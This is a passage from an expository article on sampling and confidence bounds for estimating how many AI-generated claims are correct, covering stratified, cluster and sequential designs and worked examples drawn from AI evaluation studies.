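Σ y<sub>i</sub>² (1 − π<sub>i</sub>)/π<sub>i</sub> + ΣΣ y<sub>i</sub>y<sub>j</sub> (π<sub>ij</sub> − π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub>)/(π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub>).

The sums run over the whole batch, the double sum covers pairs of different claims, and π<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that claims i and j both enter the sample. If each claim enters the sample independently of the others, π<sub>ij</sub> equals π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub> and the double sum is zero. Each correct claim then adds (1 − π)/π to the variance, which is 9 for a claim with a 10% chance of review and 999 for a claim with a 0.1% chance. In more complicated designs, the joint probabilities can be impossible to compute in practice, as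 Strief and Meeden note, so statisticians use approximations.

*Basu's elephants* (Sheen, 2024) retells a joke by the statistician Debabrata Basu that makes the same point. A circus owner wants a rough total weight for 50 elephants and plans to weigh a typical one, Sambo, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, and gives Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each of the others a chance of 1 in 4,900. The draw selects Sambo, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. The method is unbiased only because the rare draws of another elephant would give absurdly large estimates. The team should therefore vary inclusion probabilities only as far as it has good reason to.

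With independent selection, the sampled weights also won't add up to exactly 10,000, and the estimate can exceed 100%. Dividing by the sum of the sampled weights instead of N keeps the estimate from exceeding 100% but introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. Pinterest uses this kind of ratio.

To flag uneven weights, Pinterest's dashboards also report an effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish defined as (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w. In the three-stratum example, it is 185 for 300 reviews, but the actual standard error of 1.5 points is what a simple random sample of about 420 claims would give. Kish's formula accounts for the precision lost to uneven weights when heavily weighted claims vary as much as the others. Here, the most heavily weighted claims are nearly all correct and so vary less, which makes the formula's effective sample size too small.

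### Dividing the reviews among the strata

Reviewing 100 claims in each stratum was an arbitrary choice. Proportional allocation instead gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the batch, which is 210, 60 and 30 reviews in the example. Every claim then has the same inclusion probability, so the raw share of reviewed claims that are correct needs no weighting.

Proportional allocation usually gives a more precise estimate than simple random sampling. Zhu (2023, *STAT 845* lecture notes) splits the variance of correctness across the batch into variation within and between strata, and only the variation within strata affects the precision of a proportional sample. In the example, differences between strata account for 0.0213 of the total variance of 0.0987. Proportional allocation removes this 22%, which lowers the standard error from 1.8 to 1.6 points. It would not have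 lowered the standard error if all three confidence levels had been equally accurate.

It's possible to do better by reviewing more claims where the outcome is less certain. A stratum where every claim is correct needs only one review, if anyone could know that in advance, while a stratum that is half correct needs many. Neyman allocation, named after the same Jerzy Neyman who introduced confidence intervals, makes the number of reviews proportional to both the size of the stratum and its standard deviation:

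n<sub>h</sub> = n × W<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub> / Σ W<sub>j</sub>S<sub>j</sub>.

Zuev (2013), in *Math 408, Lecture 19*, states the theorem that, for a fixed number of reviews, the variance of the estimate is smallest when each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its share of the batch times its standard deviation. This holds as long as the experts review only a small part of each stratum. In the example, the standard deviations are about 0.17, 0.40 and 0.50. Multiplying them by the strata's shares gives 0.119, 0.080 and 0.050, so 300 reviews divide into about 144, 96 and 60.

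| Design | High | Medium | Low | Standard error (points) | Simple random sample with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 210 | about 60 | about 30 | 1.8 | 300 |
| Proportional allocation | 210 | 60 | 30 | 1.6 | about 380 |
| Equal allocation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 | about 420 |
| Neyman allocation | 144 | 96 | 60 | 1.4 | about 470 |

Equal allocation does well here mostly because it happens to shift reviews toward the strata with more variation. Choi and colleagues found that it can also do very badly. They had language models answer 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, and state a confidence from 1 to 100 with each answer. The stated confidence was often a poor guide to the chance of being right. On a companion test with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 percentage points.

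Choi and colleagues then simulated partial reviews of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which got 80.54% of the questions right. They sorted the answers into at most five strata by confidence, drew answers at random within each, and repeated every design 5,000 times. The estimates averaged very close to 80.54%, even though the confidence levels were miscalibrated. This is because the stratified estimator uses confidence only to sort the answers, and estimates the share of correct answers in each stratum from the random draw.

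With 200 labels, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 4.56 points under equal allocation and 2.46 under proportional allocation. The formula for a simple random sample gives about 2.8 points for 200 labels, so equal allocation was considerably worse than ignoring confidence. GPT-5.5's answers were concentrated in one or two strata, and equal allocation put most of the labels in the small remaining ones. Equal allocation makes more sense when a team also wants an estimate for each stratum. In the 10,000-claim example, the standard error for the low-confidence stratum is 4.7 points under equal allocation, compared with 9.0 under proportional allocation.

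Neyman allocation reduced GPT-5.5's typical error only from 2.46 to 2.41 points, even with the true variances, which no one would know before a real review. The variances could instead be predicted from the AI system's own scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) tested this on 19 question-answering systems that had each answered the same 1,000 questions. People had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, so the researchers could hide those verdicts, reveal 250 at a time and compare the estimates with the truth.

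Sorting the answers into ten strata by an automatic score, with proportional allocation, greatly reduced the squared error. For one system, the error was almost three times as large without the strata. Using the scores to set the allocation as well had mixed results. It lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

The failures occurred where the scores were overconfident. In one system's highest-scoring stratum, scores close to 1 implied that almost every answer was supported, so the allocation rule cut the stratum from 25 labels to 5, but only 77% of its answers were supported. The rule will likewise assign too few labels to claims when an AI system is overconfident about them. Proportional allocation doesn't depend on the scores being right, and Liu and colleagues recommend it as the starting point.

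They also caution against using too many strata. In one of their datasets, spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 strata with only two labels each, and using fewer strata gave smaller errors.

### Pilot samples

A team can also estimate the variances from a pilot, a small first round of reviews that guides the allocation of the rest. Choi and colleagues describe a version that begins with 10 random claims from each stratum. If X of a stratum's m pilot claims are correct, they estimate its precision as (X + ½)/(m + 1) and calculate the standard deviation from that. Without the added half, a stratum with 10 correct claims out of 10 would appear to have no variation, and the rule would allocate it almost no further reviews.

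Suppose the pilot in the 10,000-claim example finds 10, 8 and 5 correct claims in the three strata. The adjusted shares are then 95%, 77% and 50%, and the remaining 270 reviews divide into about 141, 81 and 48. Including the pilot, the strata get 151, 91 and 58 reviews, close to the ideal of 144, 96 and 60.

Small pilots are noisy, however. Even with a true precision of 97%, at least one of the ten high-confidence claims will be wrong in about one pilot in four. If exactly one is wrong, the high-confidence stratum gets 174 of the remaining reviews instead of 141, and the standard error is about the same as under proportional allocation.

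The pilot can also bias the estimate. If the team pools all the reviews in a stratum and takes the share correct, the result tends to be too high for strata that are mostly correct. When the pilot happens to go well, the rule assigns few further reviews, so the lucky result keeps a large influence on the average. When it goes badly, the rule assigns many more, which dilute the unlucky result.

Choi and colleagues avoid this by using the second round only to estimate the claims that the pilot left unread. For a stratum with N<sub>h</sub> claims, the estimate is

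[X + (N<sub>h</sub> − m) × p̂<sub>2</sub>]/N<sub>h</sub>,

where p̂<sub>2</sub> is the share correct in the second round. Whatever the pilot found, the second round is a random sample of the remainder, so the estimate is unbiased. The drawback is that the pilot claims now count only for themselves. In the example, the first pilot followed by this estimator gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, roughly halfway between proportional and ideal Neyman allocation.

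Liu and colleagues found that pilots often failed to reduce the error enough to make up for the labels they used, which were at least a fifth of the total. With the unbiased estimator, the two-stage design had a larger squared error than a plain proportional sample for all 19 systems. Pooling the labels gave a smaller error than the plain sample for 14 of the 19, but with a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 75% to 91% of the time. Averaging the pilot's allocation with the score-based one gave better estimates, but the intervals still contained the truth less than 95% of the time. There are more elaborate schemes, such as *TS-Neyman* (2026), which keeps updating the allocation as labels arrive.

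A team that reviews a new batch every month can often use last month's verdicts instead of running a pilot. Those verdicts can guide this month's allocation without entering this month's estimate, so they require no extra review and don't create the bias. A separate pilot is easiest to justify when the strata probably differ greatly in their variation and 10 or 20 claims per stratum would be a small share of the claims the experts can check.

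### Sampling whole documents

So far, the experts have drawn claims one at a time. That can be wasteful when the claims come from long reports, because an expert may need hours to understand a report before judging any of its claims. After that, the expert might as well check several claims from the same report. Statisticians call this cluster sampling, with each report as a cluster.

The problem is that claims in the same report, like manuscripts in the same family in OpenAI's October release, tend to be right or wrong together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if claims from the same report are no more alike than claims from different reports, and 1 if every report is either entirely correct or entirely wrong. When experts review m claims from each of a random selection of reports, the variance is larger than for the same number of independently drawn claims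 by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten claims from each of 30 reports and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 300 reviewed claims therefore provide as much information as about 300/2.8, or 107, independent ones. At a precision of 88.9%, the standard error rises from 1.8 points to about 3.0. Ignoring the clusters makes the reported interval about 40% too narrow.

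Checking more claims in the same reports soon stops helping. With 30 reports and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of claims cannot exceed 30/0.2, or 150, however many claims the experts check in each report. Adding reports raises this limit.

How many claims to check per report depends on the cost of opening a new one. Suppose an expert needs two hours to understand a report and then 15 minutes for each claim. In 135 hours, the experts could check:

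- one claim in each of 60 reports, worth 60 independent claims
- six claims in each of 38 reports, worth 114
- ten claims in each of 30 reports, worth 107

Checking six claims per report is about the best choice here. If the correlation were higher, it would be better to check fewer claims in more reports.

Claims from reports of different lengths also need different weights. If the team draws 30 of 500 reports and checks ten claims in each, a claim in a 40-claim report has an inclusion probability of 30/500 × 10/40, or 1.5%. In a report with only ten claims, the probability is 6%. Without weights, claims from short reports would count too much in the precision estimate.

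In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) combined strata, weights and clusters in a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents. They asked whether unsupported numbers were missing from the agent's files or were real results attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. They also built a program that searches an agent's result files and certifies a number when it finds a matching value in a matching context.

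The researchers split each paper's numerical claims into two strata, those the program had certified and those it hadn't. They oversampled the certified claims, which made up about 40% of the sample, to get enough of them to evaluate the program. Human annotators labeled 256 claims from 18 submissions without seeing the program's verdicts. Each claim had a weight of N/n, where N is the number of eligible claims in its paper and stratum, and n is the number sampled from them.

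Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the sample, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. Weighting reduces that share to 81%. It has a larger effect on precision. In the part of the sample that the researchers held back for a final test, the annotators could trace 46 of 60 numbers (77%) to the right source. In the weighted results, the program certified 23% of all the numbers, and annotators could trace 95% of the certified numbers and 57% of the others, which implies that about 66% of all the numbers were traceable.

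The weights correct for the choice of claims within each paper but not for the choice of papers. The weighted figures therefore describe only the sampled papers, and extending them to the rest of the benchmark's 135 submissions requires assuming that the sampled papers were typical.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap. They drew whole submissions at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until they had as many as in the original sample, and then recalculated the weighted estimate. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing whole submissions accounts for the links between claims in the same submission, whereas resampling individual claims would treat them as independent.

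A cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters, and the held-back sample had only eight. The bootstrap gave an interval of 85% to 100% for the share of certified numbers that were traceable. An exact calculation from the unweighted counts (27 of 29), which ignored the clusters, gave 77% to 99%. Allowing for clusters normally widens an interval, but here the bootstrap interval was narrower, probably partly because many of the bootstrap samples left out the submissions that contained the two failures. The wider interval is therefore safer to quote.

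### Pooled figures and the mix of claims

A single precision figure for a varied batch depends on how many claims of each type the batch contains. For example, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) evaluated Kosmos, an AI system that analyzes datasets, reads the scientific literature and writes reports on what it finds. They extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists whether each was supported or refuted. The experts found 79.4% accurate.

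The results varied widely by type of statement. The experts could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those based on the literature, but they judged only 57.9% accurate among those that combined or interpreted the two. These percentages are consistent with counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19, a total of 81 out of 102.

The 79.4% therefore reflects a mix in which slightly over half the statements concerned data analysis and fewer than a fifth were interpretations. If interpretations made up half of a report and the other two types a quarter each, the pooled accuracy would be about 71%, assuming the same accuracy for each type. If the mix were 5% interpretations, 70% data analysis and 25% literature, it would be about 83%. The 57.9% is the better figure for a reader who mostly cares about a report's conclusions, but it is based on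 only 19 statements, so its standard error is about 11 points even if the statements were independent.

Pooled figures can even rank two systems in the wrong order. A hypothetical rival to Kosmos with an accuracy of 88% on data analysis, 85% on literature and 62% on interpretation would be better at all three. But if half its statements were interpretations, 30% were data analysis and 20% were literature, its pooled precision would be only 74%. A fair comparison applies the same mix to both systems by using the stratified estimator with a shared set of weights.

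Mitchener and colleagues describe the three reports as representative but don't describe a random draw, so the results can't be weighted by inclusion probability. The 102 statements are also clustered, with an average of 34 per report. If the correlation within reports were 0.2, the design effect would be 7.6, and the statements would provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The true correlation could be much lower, but three reports are too few to estimate it well. Checking three or four statements from each of 30 randomly chosen reports would have given a much more reliable estimate for Kosmos as a whole, but the experts would have had to familiarize themselves with ten times as many reports.

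## Putting bounds on the estimate

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them. He checked each flag himself, and all five mistakes were real.

He reviewed all five flags and found them right, so the precision of that batch is exactly 100%. But a colleague thinking of trying the same thing wants to know how often such flags are right in general, and five flags are a small sample for that. If they were random draws from a very large batch, an AI system whose flags were right 80% of the time would still get all five right in about one sample in three, and a system that was right half the time would do so in about one in 32.

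### Why two standard errors can fail

The textbook 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. With five correct claims out of five, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/5), or zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This happens because the formula estimates the standard error from the observed share of correct claims, and a small sample with no incorrect claims appears to have no variation.

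The interval can also extend past 100%. For the 20 of 21 AI-scribe findings that clinicians upheld, it runs from 86% to 104%.

These are examples of a more general problem: a "95%" interval can contain the true precision much less than 95% of the time. Suppose a large batch has a true precision of 95% and experts review 20 random claims. In 36% of such samples, all 20 claims are correct and the interval collapses to 100%. The interval contains the true precision only 64% of the time. With 100 reviews, this rises to only 88%. Most of the intervals that miss are too high. In 12% of these samples, the whole interval lies above the true precision, when this should happen in only 2.5%.

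Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested Wald intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve behind these intervals.) With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so it understates the problem when nearly every claim in a batch is correct.

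The bootstrap doesn't solve this, because resampling 59 correct labels can only produce more sets of 59 correct labels, so that interval also has zero width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software gives no statistics at all for fewer than 15 items, which would rule out the five flags. That is a sensible default for software that people use without much thought, but some methods remain valid for five claims, although they give very wide intervals.

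### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, calculates the standard error differently. For each possible precision p, it asks whether the observed share p̂ is within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself implies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √[p(1 − p)/n], with z = 1.96.

The interval consists of every p that passes. For five out of five, a precision of 90% implies a standard error of 13 points, so an observed 100% is unsurprising and 90% stays in. A precision of 50% implies a standard error of 22 points, which puts the observed 100% more than two standard errors away, so 50% drops out. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, with the solution

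[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

When every reviewed claim is correct, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For the five flags, this is 5/8.84, or 57%.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that the middle of the interval is a weighted average of the observed share and one half. It is as if the experts had reviewed about four extra claims and found two correct and two incorrect. This pulls the interval away from 100% when n is small and has little effect when n is large.

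Wilson intervals have become common in AI evaluation. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses them because many of the rates it measures are close to zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends them for AI agents with only a few runs, and describes the intervals' coverage as close to nominal with as few as three runs and at extreme success rates. This overstates the coverage, since the Wilson interval from three runs contains a true success rate of 95% only 86% of the time.

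The Wilson interval can also be too narrow with more data. With 11 reviewed claims and a true precision of 95%, its coverage is about 90%. If the experts find nine of the 11 claims correct, the upper limit is 94.9%, just below the true value, and a result that low or lower occurs in about one sample in ten. Those misses are cautious because they underestimate precision, but the lower limit can also be too high. For five correct claims out of five, the interval excludes a precision of 56%, although a batch with that precision would give the same result about 5.5% of the time.

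### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. If experts find k correct claims out of n, the lower limit is the precision at which they would find k or more correct claims 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the precision at which they would find k or fewer 2.5% of the time. Software usually computes the lower limit as the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

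When all n claims are correct, the lower limit L satisfies Lⁿ = 0.025. For the five flags, L is 48%. Castillo-Ramirez's result is therefore compatible, at this confidence level, with an AI system whose flags are wrong half the time.

| Correct claims | Textbook (Wald) | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 20 of 21 | 86% to 104% | 77% to 99% | 76% to 99.9% |
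| 59 of 59 | 100% to 100% | 94% to 100% | 94% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% | 82% to 95% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true precision at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size or the precision. But its coverage is often well above 95%, which makes it wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every precision from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. For five out of five, the Bayesian interval runs from 54% to 99.6%. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson because its coverage is guaranteed even when almost all the outcomes are the same.

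The disagreement is about whether coverage should be 95% on average or at least 95% in every case. Average coverage is good enough for error bars on a chart comparing many systems. But a developer who announces that precision is "at least 95%" is making a claim about one batch, probably one with few errors, so guaranteed coverage is worth the wider interval.

### When the experts find no errors

Claiming that precision is at least some value requires only a lower limit. A one-sided lower confidence bound puts the whole 5% chance of error at that end instead of splitting it into 2.5% at each end. For the five flags, this raises the exact 95% lower limit from 48% to 55%.

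A review that finds no errors supports "at least 95%" precision only if a batch with 95% precision would pass it at most 5% of the time. This requires 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where n is the number of claims reviewed, so n must be at least 59. The same calculation for "at least 99%" gives 299. A one-sided Wilson bound would allow "at least 95%" after only 52 claims with no errors, but a batch with 95% precision would pass that review 7% of the time.

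The rule of three gives nearly the same numbers without a calculator. If experts find no errors in n random claims, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The exact limit e satisfies (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05. For a small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so e is about 3/n. For 59 claims, the rule gives 5.1%, and the exact limit is 4.95%. The rule is poor for tiny samples, giving 60% for five claims when the exact limit is 45%.

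Requiring a review to find no errors is demanding. A batch with 98% precision satisfies the statement "at least 95%", but it has only a 30% chance of passing 59 reviews without an error. A larger review can support the same statement with one error in 93 reviews, two in 124 or four in 181. With 181 reviews, the batch with 98% precision has a 70% chance of passing.

Choosing claims more cleverly can reduce the number of checks only so far. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for searches that miss relevant documents, and the same mathematics applies to batches that contain incorrect claims. Suppose an audit must rule out m or more errors among N claims, wrongly passes a bad batch at most 5% of the time, and always passes a batch with no errors. On an error-free batch, the audit must check at least 0.95 × N/m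 claims on average, even if it uses earlier labels to choose each claim. To establish that at least 99% of 10,000 claims are correct, this minimum is about 94 checks. A plain random sample needs roughly 290, so a better method could reduce the number of checks by at most a factor of about three.

### Exact bounds for a finite batch

Binomial calculations treat each reviewed claim as a draw from an endless supply. In a real batch, the experts never draw the same claim twice, so each review also reduces the number of claims left to worry about. The hypergeometric distribution takes this into account. If K of the N claims are correct, the chance of finding exactly k correct among n random claims is

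C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bounds come from the same reasoning as Clopper-Pearson. The lower limit is the smallest K for which k or more correct claims would turn up at least 2.5% of the time, or 5% for a one-sided bound.

For the earlier sample of 100 claims from 1,000, with 90 correct, the two-sided interval runs from 828 to 948 correct claims, or 82.8% to 94.8%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which ignores batch size, is only slightly wider, at 82.4% to 95.1%. Accounting for batch size helps more when the experts review much of the batch. To support "at least 95%", they need to review 59 claims from a very large batch, 56 from a batch of 1,000 or 47 from a batch of 200, and find every one correct. For "at least 99%", the number is 299 for a very large batch and 238 for a batch of 1,000.

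### What a clean check should do to belief

Bańka and Chudziak's example also relies on hypergeometric probabilities. If 2 of a document's 40 claims are false, a random check of 5 finds no errors 76% of the time. A reader who sees only the clean check can say with 95% confidence that at least 23 of the 40 claims are correct.

Bańka and Chudziak ask instead how likely the document is to be free of errors. Let r be the reader's probability, before the check, that the document has no false claims, and let q be the chance that a flawed document passes. A flawless document always passes, so Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a document is flawless once it has passed:

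r / [r + (1 − r)q].

They call this the predictive value of a pass. If the reader starts with a 50% probability that the document has no false claims, and assumes that a flawed document has 2 false claims among its 40, a pass raises that probability to only 57%, because a flawed document would probably pass too. With 10 claims instead of 40, the same check would catch most flawed documents, and a pass would raise the probability to 82%. With 80 claims, a pass would raise it to 53%.

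To reach an 80% probability that a document is sound when it might contain 2 false claims, the reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10 or 40 out of 80. Reaching 90% takes 7 out of 10 or 53 out of 80. The probability a reader needs depends on how much harm or good accepting the document would do. If accepting a flawed document would do four times as much harm as accepting a sound one would do good, accepting makes sense only when the probability is above 80%.

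Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these patterns on documents assembled from fact-checking datasets. Because the labels were known and the checks were random, this mostly verified the arithmetic. Their comparison with documents in which errors grow in proportion to length is more informative. When a fifth of the claims are false, the predictive value of passing five checks falls only from 82% to 76% as the document grows from 10 claims to 80.

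The main weakness of the approach is that it requires assuming both r and the number of errors in a flawed document. The second assumption matters a great deal. If 10 of the 40 claims were false instead of 2, the document would pass only 22% of the time. A clean check of five claims is therefore fairly good evidence against many errors but very little evidence against a couple. A lower confidence bound needs neither assumption, but it only bounds the number of errors and doesn't give the probability that there are none.

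### Bounding a stratified estimate

Binomial and hypergeometric bounds don't apply directly to a weighted estimate. In the earlier 10,000-claim example, the strata made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the batch, and experts checked 100 claims from each and found 97, 80 and 50 correct. The weighted estimate is 88.9%, and the bell-curve approximation gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 86.4%.

One alternative is Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result that makes no assumption about how labels vary except that each lies between 0 and 1. Choi and colleagues apply it to the stratified estimator. The chance that the estimate is off by at least ε, in either direction, is at most

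2 exp[ −2ε² / Σ(W<sub>h</sub>²/n<sub>h</sub>) ],

where W<sub>h</sub> is a stratum's share of the batch and n<sub>h</sub> the number of its claims reviewed. Hoeffding proved the inequality for independent draws and showed that it also holds for sampling without replacement, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) recounts.

In the example, the sum is (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01)/100 = 0.0054. Setting the probability to 5% gives ε = 10 points, so the interval runs from 79% to 99%. The one-sided bound is 79.9%. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the claims in every stratum are correct, so the interval is no narrower even though 97 of the 100 high-confidence claims were right. Choi and colleagues found in simulations that large errors were rarer than the inequality allowed.

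The bound is also tightest under a different division of the reviews, proportional allocation, which minimizes the sum at 1/300 and reduces ε to 7.8 points. Reducing ε to 3 points would take about 2,050 reviews, although the bell-curve interval is already about that narrow with 300.

A less wasteful method computes an exact bound for each stratum at a stricter level and adds up the weighted limits. With three strata and a total error allowance of 5%, each one-sided bound gets an allowance of 1.67%. The Clopper-Pearson limits are then 91.0%, 70.0% and 39.0%, and the bound for the batch is

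0.7 × 91.0% + 0.2 × 70.0% + 0.1 × 39.0% = 81.6%.

The chance that at least one of the three limits is too high is no more than 3 × 1.67%, or 5%. If none is too high, their weighted sum isn't either. The method is conservative because it sets every stratum to its lowest plausible precision at the same time, a combination that would rarely occur by chance.

The 86.4% is probably closer to what a perfectly calibrated method would give, but it depends heavily on three errors in the high-confidence stratum. If the experts had found none, the variance formula would have given zero uncertainty for the precision of 7,000 claims. The exact limit for that stratum would have been 96.0%, which allows for up to 280 errors. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which evaluates language models on detecting illicit financial transactions, uses a similar method with simultaneous hypergeometric bounds for 15 counts.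 Its intervals have some width even when a stratum shows no variation.

None of these calculations allows for clustering. When several claims come from the same report, the number of reviews must first be divided by the design effect. Anglin's simulations show that the interval must also allow for the small number of clusters.

### Stopping when the rate looks good

Every bound so far assumes that the number of reviews doesn't depend on what the experts find. A team can easily violate this assumption by accident. Suppose a batch has a true precision of 90%, and a team checks the running total after every 20 reviews, up to 100. If it stops as soon as at least 95% of the reviewed claims are correct, it has a 45% chance of reporting a precision that high. A team that always reviews 100 claims has only a 6% chance.

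Most of the difference comes from the first look, when finding 19 or 20 correct claims out of 20 by luck is fairly common. As with pilot samples, further reviews dilute only the unlucky starts, because reviewing stops after a lucky one. An interval calculated at the stopping point loses its coverage guarantee for the same reason.

Restarting the test after a failure has a similar effect. A batch with a precision just under 95% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires all 59 reviewed claims to be correct. If the team draws a fresh sample after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 22%.

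The simplest remedy is to fix the number of reviews in advance and report the result whatever it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that a team can't certify an improved version with the labels that guided the improvement. If a developer reads the errors, removes the type of claim that accounts for most of them and recalculates precision from the remaining labels, the result will tend to be too high, so the revised batch needs a fresh sample.

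### Confidence sequences

Fixing the sample size in advance can waste expert time, because the answer is sometimes clear early. With a confidence sequence, a team can check the estimate after every review and stop at any point. The sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true precision. For an ordinary 95% interval, that chance applies only to a single sample size chosen beforehand.

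Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) construct such sequences for a finite batch in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. The team starts with a "working prior", a set of weights over the possible numbers of correct claims, and uses Bayes' theorem to update the weights after each label. The interval contains every number whose current weight is more than a twentieth of its original weight.

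The result is a valid confidence sequence even if the working prior is badly wrong, though a poor prior makes the intervals wider. For the true number of correct claims, the ratio of original to current weight behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected next value is always its present value. A gambler who starts with one dollar, plays fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The true number therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping out of the interval.

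In one demonstration, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas draw balls from an urn that contains 650 green and 350 red. After 61 draws, the intervals for the two colors no longer overlap, so an observer could stop and conclude that most of the balls are green.

A confidence sequence lets a team stop at any time, but it requires more reviews. For a very large batch and a prior that treats every precision as equally plausible, supporting "at least 95%" takes 158 perfect reviews, compared with 59 under a fixed plan. With a prior that favors high precision, averaging about 95%, it takes 92. But a single error ends the fixed plan, while a team using a confidence sequence can keep reviewing.

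Researchers are trying to reduce the amount of checking this requires in AI evaluation. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' answers to the same benchmark to choose the next question, while *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines AI judgments with human labels for randomly selected items. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) looks for wrong labels in datasets, using predicted corrections to choose which records people should verify. This method typically needed substantially fewer checks than other methods that allow stopping at any time.

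### Election audits

Election officials already use sequential designs of this kind. A risk-limiting audit checks the announced result of an election against the paper ballots. Officials draw ballots at random and update the evidence for a statement such as "Alice received more votes than Bob". They stop when the evidence is strong enough or when they have examined every ballot.

*RiLACS* (2021) describes the two guarantees of a risk-limiting audit. If the announced result is wrong, the audit will correct it with high probability, and the risk limit is the largest chance that it won't. If the result is right, the audit will always confirm it, although this may take a full count. Auditors need to check few ballots in a landslide but may need to check nearly all of them in a very close race.

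Audits can also combine strata. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) considers a contest in which only some places have machine records of individual ballots. With independent audits at a risk limit of 4% in places without records and 1.04% in those with them, the overall risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.9896, just under 5%. A team can likewise divide its error allowance unevenly among strata of AI claims, as long as it does so before seeing the labels.

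For a batch of AI claims, the statement to confirm might be "at least 95% of these claims are correct". If the true precision is 99%, experts will probably confirm it quickly. If it is 95.5%, they may have to read most of the batch. Election officials can always fall back on a full hand count, but experts who only have time to review 300 of 10,000 claims can't check them all. An audit of AI claims therefore needs a third outcome, in which the experts run out of time and the statement remains unconfirmed. A developer that publishes only its confirmed statements reintroduces the bias that the sequential design removed.

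### Reporting the best of several groups

Selecting among groups breaks the guarantee in much the same way. Suppose a batch contains ten types of claim, each with a precision just under 95%, and experts review 59 claims of each type. Each type has about a 5% chance of a perfect review, so the chance that at least one type gets one is about 40%. If that happens, the developer could announce that at least 95% of claims of that type are correct. The calculation for each type would be right, but the developer would have chosen which result to announce because that type's sample happened to contain no errors.

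A group can also be the flags that one person checked. If 20 mathematicians each checked five flags from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, three or four of them would probably find all five correct, and they might be the most likely to write about it. Castillo-Ramirez ends his post by asking readers how many papers they checked, how many flags they got and how many were real. These are the right questions, provided that people with disappointing results answer too.

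The usual correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the error allowance by the number of groups. With ten groups, each bound gets 0.5% instead of 5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate what this costs when the experts find no errors:

| Statement | Reviews for one group | Reviews per group for ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% correct | 29 | 51 |
| At least 95% correct | 59 | 104 |
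| At least 98% correct | 149 | 263 |
| At least 99% correct | 299 | 528 |

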